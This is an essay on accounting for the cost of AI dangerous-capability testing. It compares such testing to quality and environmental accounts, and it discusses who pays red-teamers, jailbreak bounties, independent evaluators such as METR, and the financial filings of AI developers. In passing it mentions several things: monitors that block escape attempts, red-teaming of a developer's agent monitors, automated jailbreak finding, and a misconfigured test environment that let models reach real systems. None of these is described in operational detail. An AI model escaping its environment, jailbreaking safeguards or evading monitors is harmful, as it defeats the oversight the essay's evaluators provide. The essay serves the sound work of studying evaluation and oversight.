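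Clean results are more clearly useful for deciding where to put limited effort. If a developer is worried about both biology and hacking but has only enough engineers for one project, it gains from learning which problem is worse, even if it would have built one safeguard either way.

A test's value depends on what might follow from it, so a developer should be able to name beforehand the decision it will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to name the decision before they build anything, because it affects every other design choice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template that includes which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as a mitigation, a redesign or a refusal to release. The decision can be small. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a test on one debugging task, which can help developers fix a weakness in a coding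 agent even if the weakness is too minor to block a launch.

### How manufacturers account for inspection

Manufacturers have long had to account for the cost of inspectors, who find faulty parts but don't make good ones. In 1956 Armand Feigenbaum described a way to group quality costs by purpose. The American Society for Quality's guide *Cost of Quality (COQ)* describes the four categories that companies use today. The last column of this table adds rough equivalents in AI.

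| Category | Examples in manufacturing | Possible equivalents in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Writing specifications, training staff | Training a model to refuse, protecting it from theft |
| Appraisal | Checking materials and products, quality audits | Dangerous capability evaluations, red-teaming |
| Internal failure | Scrapping or reworking products before delivery | Retraining a model that failed a test |
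| External failure | Repairs, returns, complaints | Responding to an attack by a model on another company |

There is a close precedent for the placing of red-teaming. Radziwill and Benton (2017), in *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality*, apply the categories to computer security. They class penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a client's systems, as appraisal, and protective measures as prevention. They then add the costs up:

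- cost of conformance = prevention + appraisal
- cost of nonconformance = internal failures + external failures
- cost of quality = conformance + nonconformance

Testing therefore counts as part of the cost of meeting a standard, but nobody can mistake it for prevention. If a company inspected everything without fixing any of the defects it found, its managers would see high appraisal costs alongside high failure costs and know that something was wrong.

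This would be harder to see in AI. Manufacturers get steady feedback from returns and complaints, but the harms that dangerous capability evaluations look for are so rare and severe that a developer's failure costs could stay near zero until a catastrophe. AI developers also write their own capability thresholds and can change them, whereas product inspectors check against agreed specifications.

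The two kinds of account also serve opposite purposes. A manufacturer adds up its quality costs to reduce them and gets no credit for spending more on inspection, whereas a developer that publishes its safety share wants the number to be high. If the developer counted all four categories, an accident would make it look more responsible, because the cost of investigating and cleaning up would raise its safety spending. Failure costs should therefore stay out of the safety share, although the public would benefit from seeing them.

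Quality accounts traditionally cover a company's own costs, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others, and outsiders do some of the testing. Under current guidelines, these accounts can also cover work by external providers and the results that customers and society experience, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ASQ TR2:2024, Cost of Quality for Better Performance*.

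ANSI gives audits as an example of preventing defects, while ASQ lists quality audits under appraisal. If they still classify audits differently seventy years after Feigenbaum's article, AI developers will probably disagree about how to classify red-teaming.

### How environmental accounts treat monitoring

National statisticians produce something closer to a safety share when they add up what an economy spends on protecting the environment, and they count measurement whether or not any cleanup follows. The older international list, which Spain's statistics institute (INE) publishes as *Classification of Environmental Protection Activities and Expenditure (CEPA 2000)*, has seven areas of protection, such as air, waste and noise. Each area has a line for "Measurement, control, laboratories and the like" alongside the lines for more direct protection.

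The new classification that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 2024 keeps this arrangement. Eurostat's *Classification of Environmental Purposes* (2024) divides most environmental activity into 13 groups and gives each a separate class for monitoring and measurement. Under greenhouse gases, for example, measuring vehicle emissions counts as monitoring, while carbon capture counts as treatment. Research and development has its own division. Weather stations don't count as monitoring, presumably because their purpose isn't to reduce pollution.

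European countries are already adopting the new classification. Statistics Estonia (2026) reports using it in several environmental accounts in 2025. The UN's accounting standard still dates from 2012, but a March draft from the UN Statistics Division, *Inclusion of the Classification of Environmental Purposes (revised CEA)* (2026), proposes adding the classification to the next version.

Statisticians classify environmental spending by purpose rather than effect. Because motives are hard to observe, Eurostat looks mainly at an activity's technical nature, meaning its inputs, process and output. It uses proven effects only as a last resort, because they take more information to establish and may not appear until later. By this rule, a laboratory's monitoring of river pollution counts even if the polluter never stops. Harmful side effects don't disqualify an activity either, so wind power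 counts despite any noise or damage to wildlife.

A similar rule for AI would count a dangerous capability evaluation as safety spending even if it led to no mitigation and the elicitation also improved the product. But the technical nature of this work is a poor guide to its purpose, because elicitation for a danger test is hard to tell from work on a better product. A water-testing laboratory is much easier to tell from the factory upstream, and testing the river doesn't make the factory more productive.

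The treatment of weather stations is a better analogy. A general mathematics benchmark measures a model's ability but isn't safety work, just as a thermometer on a roof isn't pollution control.

The usual rule for an activity with several purposes is to assign the whole cost to the main one, so that nobody counts it twice. *Primary and secondary purpose* (de la Fuente and Pizarro, 2025), a draft of UN guidance, proposes recording secondary purposes as well. Where the environmental part of a cost can be separated, it would count only the extra cost, such as the price difference between an electric car and a similar petrol car. If an AI developer would have spent 60 on a hacking test for its product team anyway, and spends 80 on a version that also measures danger, this method would count 20 as safety spending. But outsiders can't check what the developer would have spent anyway.

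de la Fuente and Pizarro also describe a cruder method that governments use for development aid. Officials mark each project according to whether an environmental goal is its principal objective, a significant objective or not an objective, and the European Union then counts 100%, 40% or 0% of the budget. It would be easy to mark AI tests in this way, but the 40% is only a convention, and a developer would have every reason to mark a product test as "significant".

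Environmental statisticians can classify spending by its purpose partly because national accounts describe an economy and aren't used to grade individual companies. A factory gains little if a statistician counts its laboratory as environmental protection. An AI developer required to devote a minimum share of its spending to safety would gain a lot if its evaluations counted, so the rule for classifying them would need to be stricter, and perhaps also consider a test's effect on capabilities.

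### Separate lines for testing and mitigation

Quality accounts and environmental accounts both include measurement but list it separately from prevention. An AI developer could likewise report its spending on safety research, dangerous capability evaluations and mitigations separately. For example, it might report that it used 4% of its research compute for safety research, 4% for evaluations and 1% for developing mitigations. Readers who don't think evaluations should count as safety spending could then leave them out.

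Separate figures would also help anyone writing rules. A regulator could set minimum spending on mitigation and research that a developer couldn't meet by running more tests, and could require particular tests without setting a budget for them. Separate figures would also show if a developer moved money from mitigation to testing, which would leave a combined safety share unchanged.

But the figures have to be published in that form. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1131* (2025) requires countries to report environmental spending using the new classification, but only for broad groups such as wastewater management. Research has a separate total, while monitoring is counted within each group's total. AI developers could keep equally detailed records and still publish only a single percentage.

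Some work would be hard to label as either testing or mitigation. The nuclear red-teaming of Claude, for example, both measured a danger and supplied the basis for Anthropic's classifier. Similarly, a monitor that detects and blocks escape attempts does both jobs. One workable rule would be to count everything up to the result as testing, and anything that changes the model, its safeguards or who can use it as mitigation. The red-teaming would then be testing, and the classifier and the monitor would be mitigation. Other boundaries might work just as well, as long as a developer used the same one every year.

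A bigger problem is that the strongest mitigations may cost almost nothing. In the invented example, a developer that withholds a dangerous model gives up 10 in revenue but saves the 4 it would have spent on safeguards. Its accounts would show less mitigation spending than those of a developer that added the safeguards and released the model. Delays and restricted access raise the same problem, so developers would need to note such decisions in their accounts and, if they can, estimate the lost revenue.

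The ratio of mitigation spending to testing spending would also make a poor target. Low spending on mitigation may mean that a developer ignores bad results, or that its tests found nothing that needed fixing. If regulators rewarded a high ratio, developers could improve theirs by testing less. There is a related problem in computer security. Radziwill and Benton cite interviews with 40 executives responsible for cybersecurity, in which the results of security work got much less attention than its processes, possibly because the popular frameworks encourage companies to measure processes.

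Each major test that a developer counts as safety spending should come with a short statement of which decision it could have changed, who saw the result and what they did. The developer could provide this while keeping dangerous details confidential. A routine test with a clean result would qualify. So would a test meant mainly to develop a better method, though its cost might fit better under safety research. But if the developer can't name a decision, a reader or a method that the test might have affected, it should leave the cost out of its safety spending.

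## Who carries out the tests, and who pays them

Developers run many danger tests themselves, but they also turn to outsiders. They need extra hands and rare expertise, and the public has little reason to trust a company's word about its own product. Most outside testers belong to one of six groups:

| Tester | Typical work | Who usually pays | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Writing attacks and rating replies in bulk | The developer, through a data-labelling firm | Usually nothing |
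| Expert networks | Probing a model in their own field | The developer, by project | Little, since most projects are confidential |
| Bug-bounty participants | Looking for jailbreaks | The developer, but only for success | Whatever the programme's rules allow |
| Specialist companies | Building and running tests | Developers and investors | What the contract allows |
| Non-profits | Testing models and reviewing developers' claims | Donors, with free model access from developers | Their conclusions, without confidential details |
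| Public bodies | Testing for threats to national security | Taxpayers | Reports that leave out sensitive details |

### Contractors and experts

Developers contract out the high-volume work to data-labelling firms, which recruit people to write harmful requests, rate a model's replies or label disturbing text. These firms may charge far more than they pay their workers. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour for labelling in Kenya, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said the rate also had to cover managers, benefits and infrastructure. The workers read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text.

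In January 2025 six contractors sued Scale AI, a large data-labelling firm, alleging that work with violent and abusive prompts had harmed their mental health and that they got too little support. Scale AI told TechCrunch that it warns workers about sensitive content and lets them opt out. Red-teamers may have to think up such material themselves.

Anthropic's own account is milder. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack the company's models, and those who answered a survey generally said they had enjoyed the work. But the company was paying the people it surveyed, and anyone who found the work upsetting could have left before the survey. All three accounts also predate the models that contractors attack today.

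Experts get better terms. In September 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network of specialists in fields such as chemistry, law and medicine. It pays members for the projects they join, and said some might work only five to ten hours a year. Members can still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that projects often stay confidential indefinitely. An expert who finds something alarming may therefore have to leave it to OpenAI to tell the public.

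### Prizes for jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays only those who succeed, so the sponsor gets many attempts for little money. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to attack a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the company's new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in eight days, and that four teams shared $55,000. That is about $162 per participant, or 18 cents per exchange. Most participants earned nothing, and if each exchange took a minute, the average across the group was about $11 an hour.

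Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, paid even less per attempt in 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), entrants made 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes, or just under 10 cents per attempt. People may enter to practise or build a reputation, so this isn't necessarily unfair. But most of the labour in such a contest comes from volunteers, and a developer's accounts will show only the prizes.

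Later in 2025, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme. The programme offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, against classifiers Anthropic had not yet released. People without an invitation have less to gain, because Anthropic's general security bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic asks anyone who finds one to send it by email.

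### Why attack data is hard to label

Suppose a developer pays $50,000 for 10,000 attacks. To measure how well a new filter works, it replays the attacks and counts how many get through. As mitigation, it then trains the filter on the attacks that worked. A year later, another team writes good replies to the same attacks and adds them to the training data for the next model. Any single label the accountants gave the purchase when it was made would describe only part of what the money bought.

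Developers openly use attack data both to improve their safeguards and to test them. In another account of the 2025 challenge, HackerOne says that developers can use such findings "to improve or validate existing guardrails". Anthropic presented results from human red-teaming and its bug bounty as evidence that the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 worked. The two uses conflict because a filter trained on an attack will probably stop that attack even if it remains weak against others. A careful developer sets some attacks aside for testing, but outsiders can't see how many.

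Attack data comes closest to capabilities research in its third use, training the model itself. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two replies at each step. Some workers asked for ordinary help and others tried to provoke harmful answers. After training on both kinds of data, the larger models did better on almost all the standard language tests. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the attacks, and the researchers found that the two kinds of data partly conflicted. But a reply that handles an attack well is often clear and well informed, and a model can learn those qualities from it.

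Contractors can't settle whether their work is safety work or capability elicitation, since they may never learn how the developer uses it. The developer could record each use as it happens and split the cost between the two accordingly.

### Software that finds jailbreaks

Humans may soon do a smaller share of this work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, shows that the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. It declared the goal met on 6 October 2026.

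Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human red-teamers, using the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. It paired each of eight forbidden questions from the bounties with each of three generations of classifier, which made 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

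The 24 results are not independent, because an attack that works against one generation of classifier may well work against the next. But the system beat the best human on all eight questions. If it were only as good as the best human on each, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

It is harder to tell how fair the contest was. Anthropic built the system, chose the test and judged the result. Its announcement leaves out how it scored an attack, how much compute the system used, and whether the system had learned from earlier human jailbreaks, though Anthropic has promised a longer account. Bounty hunters may also give up early because their prize is uncertain. The original goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones.

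Even with those doubts, the result means that a developer can use software to attack a new classifier over a weekend before release, and do so again after every change. The developer would spend money on compute instead of prizes for outsiders. Nobody would have to read or write disturbing material for a few dollars an hour, but fewer outsiders would see how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's roadmap still lists bug bounties among its protections, and it makes sense to keep them because people may try attacks that the software would miss.

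### Specialist companies, non-profits and governments

Finding out what a model can do takes longer than finding a jailbreak, and developers usually go to organisations for it. Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds environments in which models practise hacking. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Irregular had raised $80 million from investors. TechFeed identifies it as the partner whose misconfigured environment let Anthropic's models reach real systems. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests after those incidents and announced on 31 August 2026 that they had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Anthropic was still responsible for the result after hiring a specialist, and it had to pay for its own investigation as well as the tests.

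Developers seldom disclose what they pay such companies, but Anthropic described one kind of deal in 2024, when it offered to fund new tests by outsiders. The Stack reported that applicants would first build a pilot version in a few weeks. Anthropic would then either pay to expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test, which the builders could also sell elsewhere. The programme covered hacking and weapons as well as "advanced" capabilities in general, so counting all of it as safety spending would include some ordinary capability tests.

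Non-profits rely on donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, funded METR and the research institute RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR was to test whether models can act on their own, while RAND focused on misuse.

Taxpayers pay for the public institutes. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI, and in 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for an American counterpart, US AISI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its skill in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards.

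A free test still costs the developer something, because it has to provide the model, answer questions and assign staff to the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list this as one reason why outsiders get so little access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

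- With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access lets testers examine everything and fine-tune the model.

Testers with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they also have more to leak. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and attackers may target the evaluator. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

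### Does METR's refusal of payment make it independent?

Several developers rely on METR to check their claims, so it matters more than its size would suggest. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR "does not accept compensation for any of this work". METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and lists foundations and wealthy individuals among its supporters. It also lists AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, so British and European taxpayers cover some of the cost of checking American companies.

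METR has tightened its rules on donations over time. Its founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept any donation made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

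METR does accept free use of the developers' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access probably isn't worth enough to make METR dependent on the developers. What it received from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million. METR spends heavily on staff because it has to compete with the developers for researchers, and it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

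*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that refusing fees is far from enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also says that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

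That last objection is the hardest to answer, and METR's own account supports it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and confidential information. Earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain reports for a company's approval, but this one did not. Any company could still withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one did. Companies could also remove confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected such decisions.

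METR, however, publicly concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to please developers would probably not have published that. Anthropic continued to work with METR, but other developers might react differently to such criticism.

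METR's funding rules address a smaller problem than its reliance on developers for access, because it can find another donor but can't get a developer's unreleased model elsewhere. The exceptions on its list of evaluations are models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could examine without their makers' involvement because anyone can download them. For closed models it needs an invitation, and it has not always received one. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from 2024, argued that METR seemed to have had no special access since its tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. METR itself described its early work as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

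Confidentiality makes it even harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would share little without these rules, but they also keep colleagues and donors from noticing if a relationship with a developer has become too close.

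### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They could then observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Today's testers usually see a nearly finished model for a few days. Anthropic and others had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

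Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic will pay directly for its own evaluation, separately from that investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding assistant. Companies ordinarily pay their financial auditors too, but the law limits what other business an auditor can do with a company it audits, and no such limits apply to Anthropic and Accenture.

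Anthropic admits that this is not how it should work, and says it would prefer pooled or government funding if there were any. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) had already recommended that the law require large developers to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review, and the developer could withhold only confidential details. Accenture doesn't own Anthropic, as far as anyone has reported, but it sells services built on Anthropic's products, so it would profit if Claude had a good reputation for safety.

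The second arrangement looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as an evaluator and reported early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Both can be true, but how much the lack of a veto protects the evaluators' independence depends on how Anthropic uses its power to require redactions. Six people is also a small team for a company that trains, tests and sells several models at once.

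METR has tried shorter stays. In early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. These visits were red-teaming exercises with a fixed end, whereas an embedded evaluator is supposed to stay and keep track of the company's decisions.

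Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on OpenAI's behalf on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

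So far both companies have chosen their own evaluators, which invites what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping" in its framework. If one evaluator in three were lenient, a developer could hire a lenient one every time, but would get one only a third of the time if a government agency assigned evaluators at random. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, and that an evaluator's staff wait before taking a job with a developer. The waiting period would matter at METR, which recruits from the same small group of researchers as developers do. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller proposal on funding and access by 15 December 2026.

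An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so. A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings will still need an audit the next year, which partly answers Gyges's objection. But an audit is not necessarily a dangerous capability evaluation. An auditor could spend most of its time checking whether a company followed its own safety framework, and someone else would still have to test what the model can do.

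## How testing costs appear in company accounts

Anyone who wants to know what a developer pays for testing would naturally look in its accounts. US technology companies usually sort their operating costs into four groups:

- Cost of revenue is what it costs to deliver the things customers have bought. For an AI developer, that is largely the computing power that answers their requests.
- Research and development (R&D) is work on new or better products.
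- Sales and marketing includes advertising and the sales staff.
- General and administrative costs include management, lawyers and accountants.

These groups help investors judge whether a company makes money on what it sells and how much it is spending on future products. Spending on safety work is spread across them. A company would probably record a researcher's salary for testing unreleased models under R&D, an engineer's for keeping a misuse filter running under cost of revenue, and a lawyer's for negotiating with outside evaluators under general and administrative costs. Carmakers don't usually report safety as a separate line either, though they spend a great deal on brakes and crash tests.

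### What counts as research and development

The costs of most dangerous capability evaluations probably count as R&D, which has its own US accounting standard, ASC 730. According to *Research and development* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, the rules on these costs date from 1974 and have changed little. They define research as a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new or significantly better product or process. They define development as turning that knowledge into a design, which includes building and testing prototypes.

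A company's R&D costs can therefore include tests that help it choose between designs, as well as tests of "preproduction prototypes and models", where "models" means trial versions of any product. They can also include the cost of developing tools for its R&D, such as a simulated network for a hacking test.

ASC 730 excludes routine work on products already on sale, such as quality control during commercial production, troubleshooting after a breakdown, and ongoing efforts to refine an existing product. It also excludes market research.

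Neither list depends on whether the tester is looking for danger. A carmaker is doing R&D whether it crash-tests a prototype or measures the prototype's top speed. If it repeats those tests on cars from the production line, it is doing quality control.

A company that pays another firm to do part of its R&D includes the fee in its own R&D costs. The firm doing the work records what it spends as a cost of fulfilling the contract rather than as R&D. If a developer paid $3 million for a hacking test, it would record $3 million of R&D, while the testing company would record $3 million of revenue and the cost of carrying out the test.

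How a company accounts for computing equipment depends on whether the equipment has other uses. If a company buys a machine for one research project and could never use it for anything else, it records the whole price as an R&D cost immediately. AI chips nearly always have other uses, so a developer that buys them records them as an asset and charges their depreciation to R&D while researchers use them. R&D costs also include a "reasonable allocation" of indirect costs, so the recorded cost of a test on a developer's own chips depends partly on how the company divides costs shared by several teams.

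Some software development falls under other standards, under which a company may record certain costs as an asset and spread them over several years. According to KPMG, new rules for software that companies develop for internal use become compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. A developer whose customers use its model over the internet without receiving a copy might have to apply such rules to part of its work. Programs written for one particular R&D project, probably including a lot of test software, stay under ASC 730.

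### Where danger tests would probably go

KPMG's examples come from manufacturing and medicine, so applying them to AI takes some inference. This is a plausible reading:

| Activity | Probable group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluation of an unreleased model | R&D | The developer is still designing the product |
| Red-teaming to help design a new filter | R&D | The filter should significantly improve the product |
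| Repeating a standard set of attacks on a released model | Cost of revenue, or general and administrative | This resembles routine quality control |
| Repairing a filter after someone gets past it | Cost of revenue | This resembles troubleshooting |
| Bounty on a classifier before its release | R&D | The developer is buying in part of its development work |
| Permanent bounty on a product in use | Cost of revenue, or general and administrative | This resembles routine testing |
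| Annual audit required by law | General and administrative | This is a cost of compliance |

Drug companies have to draw a similar boundary. KPMG says the work needed to get a new drug approved is generally R&D, however small the chance of success. Once a regulator approves the drug, the R&D project is normally complete, and later costs may belong in cost of sales or in selling, general and administrative costs.

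A drug company may do much the same work before and after approval, so its accountants have to judge which of it is R&D. Work done after approval still counts if it could lead to another approval. KPMG gives the example of a company that has approval in one country and seeks it in a second. That work is R&D even if the second country has a history of approving similar drugs. Ongoing compliance work probably doesn't count.

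For an AI model, release could be treated as the equivalent of approval, although the developer usually decides for itself when to release. If a developer ran a $1 million biology test before releasing a model, then repeated it every three months for a year, it would probably record $1 million as R&D and $4 million elsewhere. If it instead released five models over the same period and tested each one once beforehand, it would record all $5 million as R&D. The amount of testing is the same in both cases, so a rise in the R&D part of a developer's testing bill might only mean that it had started releasing models more often.

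Outsiders are unlikely to see even the testing costs that a company records as R&D. US rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not to break it down by project. Capabilities research, research on safer training methods and tests for dangerous capabilities can all go into the same figure.

### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the figures to the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new interim statements are unaudited.

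Anthropic states its public benefit purpose on the cover of the original filing as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose is too broad to help sort costs, because Anthropic could say that training a model serves it as much as testing one does.

The most relevant expense line is "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of the year, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm, gives the one for the third quarter. In this table, operating costs are simply revenue plus the operating loss:

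| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.286 billion | $16.956 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.693 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Operating costs | $16.979 billion | $17.523 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | $9.863 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure as a share of operating costs | 53% | 56% |

This line shows what Anthropic bought but not what it was for. Sacra notes that it includes spending beyond serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue does not give a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product). The line presumably also includes computing for dangerous capability tests. If Anthropic had spent $5 million on that computing in the third quarter, it would have been about 0.05% of the total, and readers could not have noticed if it had doubled or halved. Readers also cannot use this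 line to convert Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute, about 6% of research compute in one week of July, into dollars, because that would require a figure for research compute alone.

A margin might help to separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses an 85% margin in connection with the filing. But compute and infrastructure alone came to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the 85% describes the whole company in that period, it must leave out most of that spending. A reader would still need to know whether Anthropic counted its tests as research or as part of serving customers.

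The price of computing also varies. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to two items, one of which is $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It says this compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its long-term contracts. A test that uses the same number of chip-hours could therefore cost much more in one quarter than in another, so higher spending on test computing does not necessarily mean more testing.

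The other item is a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which doesn't involve any cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic still made a profit if one leaves out this charge and stock-based pay. If some of the donated money reached a non-profit that tests AI models, Anthropic's books would show it as charity. (METR, at least, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.)

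Anyone who calculates a safety share from these accounts also needs to choose the right total. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Those changes were not spending on staff, chips or tests. Adding them to the $34.5 billion of operating costs would multiply the total by 3.7 and divide any safety share by the same factor. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases is also the wrong total, because most of that spending is years away.

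Sacra, Nolan and EconoTimes mention no figure for safety, testing or contractors. They are summarising a very long document, though, so its notes or definitions could still contain one.

The filing does include information about test results in its discussion of business risks. Rijo quotes a passage, added in November, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which is the AI research threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Investors can learn from this that stronger safeguards may be coming, but not how much the testing cost.

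Some safety costs may never be recorded as expenses. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Many of these customers may have been harmless, since breaking commercial terms need not endanger anyone. But if Anthropic cut off a customer after a test showed that its model was dangerous if misused, its accounts would show lower revenue without identifying the loss as a safety cost.

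### OpenAI's 2025 figures

The writer Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited figures for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Some of this money may well have paid for danger tests, but we can't tell from the recipient alone, because a developer can use the same supplier to train models, test them and serve customers. If OpenAI had spent $20 million on danger tests that year, that would have been about 0.06% of its costs.

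### A testing bill of $20 million

Suppose a developer spends $20 million in a year testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and grant-funded and public testers spend another $4 million of their own money testing that developer's models. Starting from the $24 million total makes it easier to see what different measures miss.

| Item | Cost | In a headcount? | In a compute count? | In the developer's books? |
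|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | $6 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computing | $5 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data-labelling firm | $4 million | No | No | Yes |
| Specialist testing company | $3 million | No | No | Yes |
| Bounties | $2 million | No | No | Yes |
| Grant-funded and public testers | $4 million | No | No | No |

Staff account for 30% of the developer's $20 million bill, computing for 25%, and outsiders for the remaining 45%, or $9 million. A headcount and a compute count would together reflect only the staff and computing, which come to $11 million.

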